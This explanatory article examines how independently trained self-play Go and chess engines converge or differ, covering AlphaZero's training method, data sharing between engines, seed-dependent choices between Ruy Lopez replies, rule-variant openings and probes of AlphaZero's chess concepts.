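# Convergence of independently trained Go and chess engines on shared strategies and blind spots

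## How self-play engines learn, and which of them are independent

Go and chess engines are computer programs that evaluate positions and choose moves. For decades, programmers wrote their own knowledge of the game into these programs. Since 2017, many of the strongest engines have instead learned by self-play, in which the program plays games against itself and a neural network learns from those games. The developers supply the rules but no human examples. Several teams have trained engines this way, some more than once, and the resulting engines are alike in some respects and different in others.

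Which features independently trained engines share is a question about deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and reward. A training run is one complete training of a network from random starting weights. A result is convergent if nearly every run reaches it, whatever its random choices, and contingent if runs differ on it because of chance or small details of training. Someone who knows the game and the reward might hope to predict the convergent results in advance, but finding the contingent ones requires examining the trained network. Go and chess suit this question because the reward, winning the game, is unambiguous and because many people have repeated the training.

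### The rules of Go

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19 by 19 grid. Stones of the same colour that are connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent occupies the last liberty, the group comes off the board. The game ends when both players pass or one resigns. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes Facebook's engine of that name, which used the Chinese rules. Under these rules, each player scores a point for every intersection they occupy or surround. White also gets a bonus for moving second, called komi, which is usually 7.5 points because the half point prevents ties.

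An empty point that a group encloses is an eye. An opponent's stone placed there has no liberty of its own, so it survives only if it captures the group by filling its last liberty. A group with two separate eyes is safe, or "alive", because the opponent would have to fill both at once. A group that has no room for two eyes and cannot connect to a living group is usually dead, even while its stones are still on the board. Much of the difficulty of Go is in telling living groups from dead ones. An engine that mistakes a dead group of forty stones for a living one misjudges the score by at least eighty points, because it counts at least forty intersections for the wrong player and each one shifts the margin by two.

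### The training loop

DeepMind, a London AI company, published the method in 2017. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) applied it to Go in a program named AlphaGo Zero. Later that year, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a simpler form of the method, with versions trained for chess, shogi and Go. Most self-play engines since then have used the same method.

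The core of a self-play engine is a neural network, a function with millions of adjustable weights, written θ. It takes a position s and returns two outputs, (p, v) = f_θ(s). The vector p, called the policy prior, gives each move a probability before the engine looks ahead. The value estimate v, a number between −1 and +1, predicts the result for the player to move. The weights start out random, so the first games are random play.

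The program looks ahead with a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a growing tree of continuations one visit at a time. For every move a in a position s, the search keeps the prior P(s, a), the number of visits so far N(s, a), and the average Q(s, a) of the value estimates found beyond that move. Each visit starts from the current position and keeps taking the move with the largest Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where

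U(s, a) = c · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)).

When the path reaches a position new to the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search averages the resulting v into the Q of every move along the path, switching the sign for the other player's moves. Q is higher for moves that have led to good evaluations. U is higher for moves with a high prior and few visits. It shrinks each time the search tries the move and grows slowly while the search tries other moves. The constant c sets the balance between Q and U. DeepMind's papers did not give its value, and Tian and colleagues settled on 1.5.

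How soon the search first tries a move depends heavily on the move's prior. Suppose c is 1.5 and the favourite move has a prior of 0.6, four fifths of all visits and an average value of 0.10. In AlphaGo Zero, an unvisited move starts with a Q of zero, so another move with a prior of 0.01 gets its first visit after about 160 visits to the position. With a prior of 0.001, it would need nearly 6,000. AlphaGo Zero made only 1,600 visits for each move it played, so it would normally not have tried that move at all, however good it was.

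Once the visits are used up, the program picks a move with probability proportional to N(s, a)^(1/τ), where the "temperature" τ controls how much it varies its play. It does this for both sides until the game ends with a result z, which is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and, in chess, 0 for a draw. Every position in the game goes into a store together with the search's visit shares, written π, and the result. The training process then draws positions from the store and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

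l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c′‖θ‖².

The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result, the second pulls the policy prior towards the moves that the search visited most, and the last keeps the weights small. Because the search usually finds better moves than the prior alone, the network gradually learns to predict in a single evaluation what previously took 1,600 visits to find. The improved network then plays the next round of games, and the process repeats. The smaller version of AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in about three days, and the larger one played 29 million in about forty.

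DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero differ in several ways. AlphaGo Zero used a new network for self-play only if it won more than 55 per cent of 400 games against the current best, while AlphaZero always used the latest network. AlphaGo Zero estimated the probability of a win, whereas AlphaZero estimated the expected result, including draws. AlphaGo Zero also trained on rotated and reflected copies of each position, and rotated or reflected positions at random during the search. AlphaZero did neither, because the rules of chess and shogi do not have the same symmetries as Go. DeepMind tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings for Go, but used the same AlphaZero settings for Go, chess and shogi, apart from the scale of the exploration noise.

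### Where chance enters

The initial weights are the most obvious random choice. During self-play, AlphaGo Zero also mixed random noise into the prior at the root of each search, replacing p_a by 0.75·p_a + 0.25·η_a, where η is drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.03. This distribution tends to put most of its weight on a few moves, so a move with a prior of 0.001 can get visits it would otherwise never have had. Move selection was also random for the first 30 moves of each game, when τ was 1 and the program chose moves with probability proportional to their visits. After that it always played the most visited move. The positions for each update were also drawn at random.

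A seed is the number that fixes these random choices, and two seeds give two runs of the same system. In practice, the seed may not fix everything. AlphaGo Zero's self-play, training and evaluation ran in parallel on many machines without waiting for one another, so hardware timing probably also affected training.

The effects of chance on many features average out over millions of games, but feedback in self-play can preserve others. If an early network happens to prefer one opening, it plays more games with that opening, learns its positions better, and may keep preferring it for that reason. The search counteracts this only where the neglected opening is better. If the two are equally good, nothing in the loss corrects the preference.

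### One correct value, many correct moves

Go and chess are two-player zero-sum games with perfect information: one side's gain is the other's loss, and both players see the whole position. In such a game, provided that it must end, every position has exactly one correct value. The proof works backwards from finished games, where the rules give the result. Write s·a for the position after move a, as the opponent sees it. Then

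v*(s) = max over a of −v*(s·a).

The maximum is a single number, but any number of moves may reach it. For Go on a 7 by 7 board the value is known. In *SAI a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues give the correct komi as 9, meaning that both sides can then secure a draw. For chess the value is not known, but Silver and colleagues report a strong belief that best play leads to a draw. If so, every first move that keeps the draw is equally good in theory, whether it leads to a quiet opening or a sharp one.

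In ordinary Go, too, many moves count as perfect in a won position, because a program that maximises its chance of winning gains nothing from a larger margin. Morandin and colleagues complain that engines choose slack moves when they are ahead and often win by very little.

Well-trained runs should therefore agree on who stands better, and on the move wherever only one move holds the result. Elsewhere they may differ. Even agreement on who stands better is not guaranteed, because the network is trained on the results of games against itself rather than on v*, so v approximates the average outcome between two players with its own habits and weaknesses. Search and training tend to correct those weaknesses in positions that come up often in self-play, but positions that hardly ever come up get little or no correction, even when they have a single right answer.

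### Strength, moves, representations and errors

Four different things can converge, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

Strength is the easiest property to compare because engines can play each other. The usual measure is the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. AlphaZero beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40, and Tian and colleagues judged their engine arguably comparable to DeepMind's networks of the same size. Ratings are less reliable when networks play only others from the same family, and KataGo's may run high for this reason, according to its training site.

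Strong players can often choose different moves, and players of unequal strength can often choose the same ones. Silver and colleagues trained one network to imitate human games and compared it with a self-play network of the same size. The imitator predicted the professionals' move in 54.3 per cent of test positions and the self-play network in 49.0 per cent, yet the self-play program overtook the imitator within a day of training. Engines must also be compared with the same amount of search. AlphaGo Zero's final network was rated 3,055 when it played the move with the highest prior, without search, and 5,185 with search, a difference large enough to make them different players. Two engines may have different priors and still play the same move after 1,600 visits.

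A network's internal representation is what it computes on the way to its outputs. Researchers study it with probes, simple models trained to predict a chosen concept, such as king safety, from the network's activations. Networks that rank the same moves highest could in principle do so through different computations.

Identifying an engine's errors requires a standard of truth outside the engines. Chess endgames with very few pieces offer one, because exhaustive calculation has settled the value of every position. *Road to Perfection* (2021) counts the wrong moves of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine of the AlphaZero type, in endgames with three and four pieces, both for the policy network alone and with full search. Mistakes remained even in these endgames. Scattered mistakes are to be expected from imperfect training. A blind spot is a class of positions that an otherwise very strong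 engine systematically misjudges. A blind spot shared by separate runs is harder to explain than a shared strength, because the reward pushes every run towards good play but not towards any particular mistake. The cause must therefore lie in the method, the network design or the data.

### Which engines share data

Data is the possibility to check first, because several of the well-known engines have learned from one another.

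Each training run of DeepMind's programs started from random weights and used only its own games, although the team tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings on networks from earlier runs. ELF OpenGo also generated its own games, about 20 million of them in its main run, and took only the published method from DeepMind. The history of an earlier prototype, from April 2018, is less clear because the Facebook team changed its code during training and the run cannot be repeated.

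Facebook (2018) released the prototype's code and model under a permissive licence at the start of May. Until then, the strongest open Go engine had been Leela Zero, which the programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto began as a copy of AlphaGo Zero. According to *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022), its public training ran on volunteers' computers from October 2017 to February 2021. In the project's description, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, the developers call it a "fairly faithful reimplementation" with small repairs, such as an extra input plane that lets the network detect the edge of the board equally well for both colours. ELF beat Leela Zero by 980 games to 18. The Go player Uberdude reported in *Facebook release Zero bot, open source code/weights* that somebody had converted the ELF weights to Leela Zero's format within days, though the first conversion was faulty.

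Leela Zero then trained on ELF games. Contributors to the *Leela Zero progress thread* on the Online-Go forum counted more than 200,000 of them in mid-2018, and reported that Pascutto would not let them exceed half of the 500,000 games in the training window. A later page of the thread describes a larger network, trained on both ELF and Leela games, whose own games would go back into the main series. The contributors were following the project at the time, not keeping an official log, so their exact counts may be off. But they treat the borrowing itself as common knowledge and discuss what will happen when it stops.

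361points' *Facebook ELF Influence On LeelaZero Opening Patterns* shows how this makes engines harder to compare. The 3-3 invasion, a stone played deep in the corner underneath an enemy stone, had long ranked first among Leela Zero's corner patterns. It dropped to tenth place in the network promoted late on 20 May 2018, and to twelfth in the next network. The timing suggests that ELF influenced the change, but the article leaves open whether it was chance. The forum thread also mentions that the project had changed a temperature setting in the same period, so nobody can now say what Leela Zero would have played without ELF.

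KataGo, started by David J. Wu of the trading firm Jane Street, developed more independently. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, borrowed minor techniques from Leela Zero, but the network started from random play and learned from its own games. It also predicts the final score and the owner of each point. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) lists further differences from AlphaZero, including a hand-made input that marks ladders, a kind of capturing sequence. Since November 2020, a public training run has continued from where Wu's earlier run ended. In April 2026 it began to use a network from the outside group ZhiziGo for self-play, and ZhiziGo's additional training data also became public, so the most recent KataGo networks are no longer purely the product of KataGo's own training.

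There is much less to say about the commercial Go engines. Tian and colleagues list Golaxy and FineArt as proprietary. *Spatial Average Pooling for Computer Go* records that PhoenixGo, a partly open engine from the Chinese company Tencent, defeated FineArt at a tournament in April 2018. That result is some evidence of strength, but it doesn't show where the training games came from.

Chess engines borrow from each other on a far larger scale, and both sides have announced it. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero* article, Gary Linscott, a co-author of the older engine Stockfish, started Leela Chess Zero by adapting Leela Zero's code to chess. Leela Chess Zero's *lc0 training* (2018) describes training that began with only the rules and random weights, and mentions two series of networks being trained separately at the time. Stockfish uses a different kind of search,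 alpha-beta, and for most of its history programmers tuned its evaluation by hand. Stockfish 12 added a small neural network for evaluation, according to its release notes. Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (June 2021) welcomed a new Stockfish network trained on Leela's data. The network in the next release, Stockfish 14, was trained on billions of positions evaluated by Leela and billions evaluated by Stockfish. For Stockfish 18, the developers put the data from Leela at over 100 billion positions.

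| Engine | Team | Network | Source of training games | Known borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | DeepMind | Residual convolutional, 20 or 40 blocks | Own self-play | Search settings from earlier runs; no games |
| AlphaZero | DeepMind | Residual convolutional | Own self-play, a separate run for each game | AlphaGo Zero's method; no games |
| ELF OpenGo | Facebook AI Research | Residual convolutional, 20 blocks | Own self-play | DeepMind's published method |
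| Leela Zero | Gian-Carlo Pascutto and volunteers | Residual convolutional, 15 blocks in April 2018, larger later | Volunteers' self-play, plus ELF games from 2018 | ELF OpenGo's games |
| MiniGo | Open-source developers | Residual convolutional | Own self-play | DeepMind's published method |
| SAI | Morandin and colleagues, with Pascutto | Leela Zero's design with a changed value output | Own self-play, first on small boards | Leela Zero's code |
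| KataGo | David J. Wu, later with volunteers | Residual convolutional with global pooling and extra outputs | Own self-play | Techniques from Leela Zero; ZhiziGo networks and data in 2026 |
| Golaxy | Commercial developer | Not public | Not public | Unknown |
| FineArt | Tencent | Not public | Not public | Unknown |
| Leela Chess Zero | Gary Linscott, later with volunteers | Residual convolutional; transformers since 2022 | Volunteers' self-play | Leela Zero's code |
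| Stockfish's neural evaluation | Stockfish project | Small, fast network inside an alpha-beta search | Positions with evaluations by Stockfish and Leela | Leela Chess Zero's data since 2021 |

Agreement between engines is weaker evidence of convergence when one has learned from another's games. Suppose that two openings are equally good and that each training run settles on one at random. Four independent runs all agree with probability one in eight, so their agreement would be fair evidence of something other than chance. If two of the four learned their preference from a third, only two choices are independent, and the probability rises to one half. Leela Zero's openings after May 2018 and Stockfish's evaluations after June 2021 should therefore count for less when they match those of the engine they borrowed from. Shared errors should also count for less, because an engine can learn them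 from the borrowed data. In Go, KataGo before 2026, Leela Zero before May 2018 and ELF OpenGo provide much better evidence.

The three engines are still not fully independent, because they share a design. All of them combine a convolutional network with the same type of search and nearly the same loss, so a feature common to all three might come from the game or from that design. Finding out which requires an engine with a different architecture, such as the later transformer networks of Leela Chess Zero or a Go engine built on a transformer. Disagreement between engines is easier to interpret. When Stockfish and Leela judge a position differently despite billions of shared training positions, the shared data cannot be the reason, and the difference more likely comes from the network and the search.

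## Four AlphaZero runs and their replies to the Ruy Lopez

Engines from different teams differ in code, hardware and sometimes data, so a disagreement between them can have many causes. If a team trains one program several times and changes only the seed, any disagreement between the runs is due to chance. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) did this for chess in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. Much of their paper uses probes to look for human chess concepts inside the network, but it also follows the opening moves of several runs from random play to full strength.

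Each run lasted a million training steps, compared with 700,000 for the original AlphaZero. Each step adjusted the network's weights using a batch of 4,096 positions. The program made 800 search visits for each self-play move, and after every 1,000 steps it began using the newest network to generate self-play games.

### Two answers to one opening

In the Ruy Lopez, both players first advance the pawn in front of the king two squares (1.e4 e5). White then attacks Black's pawn with a knight, and Black defends it with a knight (2.Nf3 Nc6). On the third move, White attacks the defending knight with a bishop (3.Bb5).

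Black has two main replies. The traditional one is 3...a6 (the dots mark a move by Black), which attacks the bishop with a pawn. White must then either exchange the bishop for the knight or move it away. The other is 3...Nf6, the Berlin Defence, which attacks White's pawn on e4 with Black's other knight. White usually castles, Black takes the pawn, and White wins a pawn back a few moves later.

McGrath and colleagues recorded the policy prior in this position at the end of four runs:

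| Run | 3...a6 | 3...Nf6 | 3...Bc5 | All other replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.2% | 5.5% | 0.7% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 92.8% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 4.6% | 88.9% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| 4 | 85.8% | 7.7% | 1.3% | 5.2% |

Two runs settled on one move and two on the other, but the two moves together hold between 93.5 and 94.8 per cent of the prior in every run. In this small sample, the runs therefore converged on the same pair of candidate moves, while the choice between them was contingent.

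According to the paper, it is no surprise that the two replies are partly interchangeable, since in chess theory there is no major difference between them. ChessBase, the chess software company that supplied the study's human games, calls them equally good and concludes that there is no "unique" good chess player. Nobody has proved that they are equally good, and the position is far too complex for exhaustive calculation. Players long thought the Berlin slightly worse for Black than 3...a6. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, did much to change their minds by using it in his 2000 title match against Garry Kasparov. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) quotes his account of that choice. Engines of the 1990s rated the endgame that often follows as about one pawn better for White, but Kramnik thought Black's only real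 problems were losing the right to castle and the difficulty of connecting the rooks. Modern engines rate most of the resulting positions as equal.

*Diversifying AI* (2023) trained a group of AlphaZero players with an added objective that rewarded them for reaching different kinds of positions. It reports that the players chose different moves in eight popular openings, and that grandmasters play all of those moves at the highest level, although some are niche. The added objective was meant to produce such differences, whereas those between McGrath and colleagues' runs came from the random seed alone.

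Four runs are too few to show how often AlphaZero would choose each reply. If every run has the same fixed chance of ending with the Berlin, a two-two split is compatible with a chance anywhere from about 7 to 93 per cent. The original AlphaZero's match against Stockfish gives a little more evidence for the Berlin. Silver and colleagues printed ten games from that match, including two Ruy Lopez games in which AlphaZero played Black, and it answered 3...Nf6 in both.

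### What the runs shared

At the start of training the prior is close to uniform, so the network gives a poor first move such as 1.f3 about as much weight as a good one. This lasts for about 25,000 steps. Then 1.e4 and 1.d4, which advance the king's pawn and the queen's pawn two squares, gain weight within around 30,000 steps. The main rise of 1.e4 takes only 10,000 steps, or one per cent of training. The paper charts the first moves of three runs, and in all three the prior shifts quickly from near uniformity to the moves people commonly play.

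Black's replies develop in the same period. Four of the twenty legal replies to 1.e4 (1...e5, 1...c5, 1...e6 and 1...c6) start with a combined prior probability of 20 per cent, an even share, and soon reach 80 per cent. After 1.e4 e5, the network raises the probability of both 2.d4 and 2.Nf3, then lowers that of 2.d4 almost as quickly. The basic openings are in place by about 60,000 training steps, and the remaining 940,000 steps refine them.

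McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network learns openings only once it understands enough about material, an explanation that applies to any seed. The network learns most of what it knows about the value of the pieces between 10,000 and 30,000 steps. Until then, a better opening position hardly affects the result, because both sides lose pieces for nothing later in the game. After that, a sound first move improves the results.

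The exact timing probably depends more on the training settings than on chess. The paper notes that replacing the self-play network faster or slower would shift it. It also rules out the possibility that the rise begins when the initial stock of random games runs out, since those million positions are used up before step 250, and the self-play network has changed 25 times by step 25,000. But the paper covers only the configuration that produced the strongest play in a search over settings. Other settings might change the number of steps before the rise, and perhaps how often a run ends with the Berlin.

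The runs also narrowed their first moves by similar amounts. The paper measures this with entropy, which for move probabilities p_i is

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i.

An entropy of H bits is equivalent to a choice among 2^H equally likely moves. A uniform prior over White's 20 legal first moves has an entropy of 4.32 bits. After a million steps, the first three runs had entropies of 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits, or about 6.8, 7.0 and 8.1 moves. Runs 1 and 2 had nearly the same entropy but answered the Ruy Lopez in opposite ways, so similar entropies are little help in predicting which moves networks will choose later in the opening.

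### The opposite path in human play

Human players' first moves as White became more varied over time. McGrath and colleagues used human games from ChessBase's database, the earliest from 1475. Between 1400 and 1800 nearly everyone opened with 1.e4, and the entropy of White's first move was only 0.33 bits, equivalent to about 1.3 equally likely moves. In the early twentieth century 1.d4 became slightly more popular than 1.e4, and flexible moves such as 1.c4 and 1.Nf3 later became more common. By the end of the century the entropy in top-level play was 1.87 bits, or about 3.7 equally likely moves.

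Part of the contrast comes from the starting points, since a random network has little room to broaden its choices, and human players, who began with one strong habit, had little room to narrow theirs. The early human data are also thin, with 135 games for four centuries, compared with roughly 10,000 per decade in the twentieth. The final figures of 2.76 and 1.87 bits don't show that AlphaZero plays a wider range of first moves than grandmasters do, because they measure different things. The human entropy is based on moves that people played in games, while the network's describes a prior that keeps some weight on every legal move, partly because training games include random noise.

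The history of the Berlin Defence is a better comparison because it concerns a single move. Human players took centuries to appreciate it. In the run the paper illustrates, the network came to prefer it soon after mastering the basics of the game. But two of the four runs never came to prefer it, so AlphaZero's training does not reliably lead to either the modern human favourite or the older one.

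### How chance can settle a tie

A calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how equally good moves can end up with very unequal priors. Suppose Black has only two sensible replies, with priors of 0.55 and 0.45, and the search makes 800 visits in this position. Each visit goes to the move with the larger Q + U, so the two sums stay nearly equal.

If both moves have the same value, their bonuses must also be equal, which means

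0.55 / (1 + N₁) = 0.45 / (1 + N₂).

The search then divides its visits in proportion to the prior, with about 440 for the first move and 360 for the second. Training moves the prior towards the visit shares, which are again 0.55 and 0.45. The search does not move the prior back to an even split, however the first move got its lead.

Now let the second move have a value 0.02 higher. Values run from −1 to +1, so this is a difference of one percentage point in the expected score. The exploration constant c also matters here, and this example sets it to 1.25. The search now balances when

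1.25 · √800 · (0.55 / (1 + N₁) − 0.45 / (1 + N₂)) = 0.02,

which gives about 351 visits to the first move and 449 to the second. The order has reversed. If the network learns these shares exactly and the lead persists, the first move gets about 270 visits in the next round and only about 104 in the fifth. A tiny difference in value can thus produce a strong preference within a few rounds.

The lead may not reflect a real difference between the moves, because Q comes from the network's own estimates. Early in training, these estimates contain errors much larger than 0.02, and the errors depend on which games the run has played. One run may overrate 3...a6 for a while, and another may overrate 3...Nf6.

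If the replies were exactly equal in value, the priors in the table probably would not arise. On average, the random noise at the start of each search adds the same amount to the prior of each of Black's 30 legal replies. In the example, this would change a 55 to 45 split between equally valued replies to about 54.9 to 45.1 in one round, and the difference would fade over hundreds of rounds. To keep a prior near 90 per cent, each network's value estimates must therefore slightly favour the reply it plays most. This would be expected if a network handles the positions it plays most often better than others, but the priors alone cannot confirm it.

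The table also doesn't show what each network would play after a search. Run 2 gave 3...a6 a prior of 2.0 per cent and 3...Nf6 a prior of 92.8 per cent. With the same constant, and ignoring the other replies, 3...a6 would need a value lead of about 0.08 to catch up with 3...Nf6 within 800 visits, so the prior would usually decide the move in a search of that length. But against Stockfish, AlphaZero had a minute per move and searched about 80,000 positions per second. Over nearly five million visits, a lead of less than 0.01 would be enough, so a long search could bring some of the runs back into agreement.

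Preferring different replies to the Ruy Lopez does not put the networks at a disadvantage in chess, because each can play its own reply whatever the others would have chosen. In a cooperative game, however, two runs with incompatible conventions can fail together even if each does well with copies of itself.

### Openings under altered rules

If the rules largely determine the openings, changing a rule should change the openings in ways that a chess player can explain. Tomašev and colleagues trained AlphaZero from scratch on ordinary chess and on nine variants, using the same settings and a million training steps each time. They then examined its priors and the main lines it chose after a fixed first move, with about a minute per move.

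They also measured how far each set of openings departed from ordinary chess, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities that two networks' priors give to the same opening sequence s, the divergence is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log(p(s) / q(s)).

The divergence is zero when the networks give every sequence the same probability. The figures below use natural logarithms, so they are in nats, and they cover sequences of 20 single moves. The sequences come from ordinary chess when a variant adds moves, and from the variant when it removes them. Otherwise one network would assign zero probability to sequences that the other plays, and the divergence would be infinite.

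| Rule | Opening play | Divergence from ordinary chess |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 1.d4 has 38% of the prior; the Berlin is the preferred defence after 1.e4 | – |
| Stalemate counts as a win | The Berlin is again the main line after 1.e4 | 2.5 to 2.6 |
| No castling in the first ten moves | 1.e4 e5 2.Bc4, with both sides castling by move 12 | 7.2 |
| Pawns may step back one square | The French Defence (1...e6) after 1.e4 | 11.7 |
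| Pawns may always advance two squares | 1.d4 has 66% of the prior; the Sicilian Defence (1...c5) after 1.e4 | 11.9 |
| No castling at all | The Sicilian Defence after 1.e4 | 13.2 |
| Pawns advance only one square at a time | 1.d3, 1.e3, 1.c3 and 1.h3 together have 60% of the prior, compared with 13% in ordinary chess | 20.3 |

Several of these changes have a clear cause. In the Berlin, White's main fourth move is to castle, so that line disappears when castling is illegal. The openings after 1.e4 also become less forced. Tomašev and colleagues convert the entropy of the next 20 moves into an equivalent number of equally likely lines, which rises from about 20 billion in ordinary chess to about 810 billion without castling. A known drawback of the French Defence is that Black's bishop gets stuck behind its own pawns. If pawns can move backwards, Black can develop the bishop to b7 and later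 reopen its diagonal by retreating the pawn from d5 to d6.

The stalemate variant changes the least. Stalemate, in which the player to move has no legal move but is not in check, is normally a draw. Making it a win affects some endgames but leaves every opening move legal. The resulting network also chose the Berlin. After White's eleventh move, its main line reaches the same position as the most likely line in the ordinary network's prior, although a few of the moves come in a different order. Once Black has chosen the Berlin, good play may leave few alternatives, which would let separate runs agree for many moves.

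The study compares only one network for each set of rules, so a difference between two of them could come from the rule or from the seed. The four runs of McGrath and colleagues show roughly how large the seed's effect can be. At the single position after 3.Bb5, the priors of runs 1 and 2 diverge by about 2.5 to 3.2 nats, depending on which run supplies the probabilities p. In games that reach the Ruy Lopez, a new seed can therefore change the openings as much as the stalemate rule appears to. Effects as large as those of the pawn rules are much harder to attribute to chance, especially where the rule forbids the usual moves or explains the new ones.

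In 2020, Tomašev and colleagues wrote that AlphaZero strongly preferred the Berlin in ordinary chess, and noted that this matched the human consensus on its solidity. A year later, two of the four runs gave the Berlin less than 8 per cent of the prior, so the 2020 finding applies to the network that team had trained, not to AlphaZero in general.

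## Human chess concepts inside AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero

Two runs of AlphaZero can respond to the Ruy Lopez differently and still evaluate chess positions in much the same way. Researchers test whether they do by applying probes to each network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next.

### How a probe works

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. Some are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the player to move has both bishops. Others are scores from Stockfish 8, which predates Stockfish's neural network. Stockfish 8 evaluates a position by adding up separate scores for material (the pieces each side has), mobility (how many squares they attack), king safety, threats and other features. The team took 93 concepts from Stockfish and programmed another 116.

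AlphaZero's network has 20 blocks of layers in sequence, and each block outputs 16,384 activations, or 256 for every square. For one block at one point in training, the probe estimates the concept from the activations z:

g(z) = wᵀz + b.

For a yes-or-no concept, a logistic function turns this sum into a probability. Training the probe changes only w and b and leaves the AlphaZero network as it is. If a numerical concept has the values c₁, …, c_N in N positions, the training minimises

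(1/N) Σ (g(z_n) − c_n)² + λ‖w‖₁ + λ|b|.

The first term is the probe's error. The second penalises the absolute size of the weights, which drives most of them to zero, so the probe relies on a small fraction of the activations. A more powerful probe might learn to compute the concept itself, so its success would be poor evidence that AlphaZero represents the concept. Even a linear probe can overfit. Without the penalty, a probe with 16,384 weights trained on 100,000 positions would fit about 16 per cent of the variance in its training data even if the concept values were pure noise.

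The positions came from 100,000 human games, which the team drew at random from ChessBase's archive. After removing duplicates, they trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions and tested it on others. Every network saw the same human positions, so a change in a probe's score must come from the network and not from the games it happens to play. The score for numerical concepts is

r² = 1 − Σ (c_n − g(z_n))² / Σ (c_n − c̄)²,

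where c̄ is the concept's average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

Two controls help to interpret the score. The first applies the probe to the raw input, which lists the pieces square by square. If the probe does well there, the concept needs hardly any computation. The second replaces the concept with random numbers to check that the probe cannot fit an arbitrary target, and its score was zero everywhere. In the 2022 journal version of the study, McGrath and colleagues add that a network with random weights provides a third baseline because, like the trained network, it spreads the position over many more numbers than the input does, which could make a concept easier to fit by accident.

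A rising score means the network has put information about the position into a form a linear model can use, since no layer can add information that the input lacked.

### What the probes recovered

Stockfish's total score is a demanding test because it combines all the other terms. Early in training, probes can barely recover it. Their accuracy begins to climb after 16,000 training steps, and from 64,000 steps onwards r² exceeds 0.75 after ten blocks of the network. At 0.75, the probe's typical error is half that of always guessing the average. Accuracy for many other concepts starts to rise at around 32,000 steps, in the same period as the standard openings appear.

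In a trained network, the scores usually climb over the first ten blocks and then level off. McGrath and colleagues infer that the later blocks either select moves or compute features that aren't on their list. For a few concepts, including threats and Stockfish's version of material, the score peaks early and then falls. The network may use this information and then discard it, or store it in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Stockfish's material score also includes adjustments for the position, which the two engines may calculate differently. A plain difference in piece count becomes easier to recover in the later blocks.

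The probes barely detected some concepts, many of which concern pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a player's bishop. The network may still represent these concepts. The penalty on the probe's weights limits it to a few activations, which may be too few to cover so many pawns. McGrath and colleagues give a similar example for captures. If the network uses an activation on a queen's square to mark that the opponent can capture it, a sparse probe might use only the squares where this happens most often and miss the rest.

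Among the positions where the probe's estimate of the total score was furthest from Stockfish's, the probe rated 12 too favourably for White, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore such captures because its search plays them out before evaluating. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network needs to anticipate the next capture. The probe for mate threats, which tests whether the opponent could give checkmate at once if it were their turn, gives further evidence of this anticipation, because its accuracy rises throughout the network.

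Testing for a list of human concepts cannot reveal any others, so the team also broke the activations of each block into 36 recurring patterns, 720 in all, without specifying what the patterns should represent. A few were easy to recognise, such as one in the third block that counts how many of the opponent's pieces can move to each square. Most of the patterns in the later blocks remain unexplained, so the resemblance to human chess is best established for the first half of the network.

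### Piece values and the order of learning

Beginners learn to count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. To find AlphaZero's equivalents, the team fitted a formula to its value estimate:

v ≈ tanh(w_P d_P + w_N d_N + w_B d_B + w_R d_R + w_Q d_Q + b).

Each d is the difference in how many pieces of one type the two sides have, and each w is the weight of that type. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and +1. Dividing every weight by the pawn's gives piece values on the usual scale, and after 128,000 training steps these settle close to the conventional values.

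The piece weights are the best-replicated result in the study, because McGrath and colleagues averaged them over three seeds. They are also the result one would most expect independently trained networks to share. A queen can move to more squares than a knight whatever openings a network prefers, and a network that predicts results has to take this into account. The formula summarises the value estimate but does not show that the network adds up pieces, and AlphaZero often gives up material for an attack.

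The team then replaced the piece counts with six Stockfish scores to see which best predicted the value estimate at each stage. Material came first in both versions of the study, ahead of king safety and mobility, but its exact starting point depends on how small a weight counts. In the preprint, its first use is at 16,000 training steps. The journal version, which has error bars from three seeds, detects small weights for material and for space (control of safe squares behind one's own centre) after only 2,000. King safety, threats and mobility become detectable there after 8,000 steps and important at 32,000.

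Vladimir Kramnik reached a similar conclusion from the games alone. Before he had seen the other results, the team gave him 100 games from each of three matches between successive versions of one training run:

| Match | Result for the later version | Main difference, according to Kramnik |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 steps against 16,000 | 100 wins | The earlier version misjudges material in complex positions and loses pieces in exchanges |
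| 64,000 against 32,000 | 79 wins, 20 draws, 1 loss | The later version understands king safety better and makes sound long-term sacrifices |
| 128,000 against 64,000 | 52 wins, 20 draws, 8 losses (the published figures add up to 80 games) | The later version knows which attacks will fail, accepts the sacrifice and defends |

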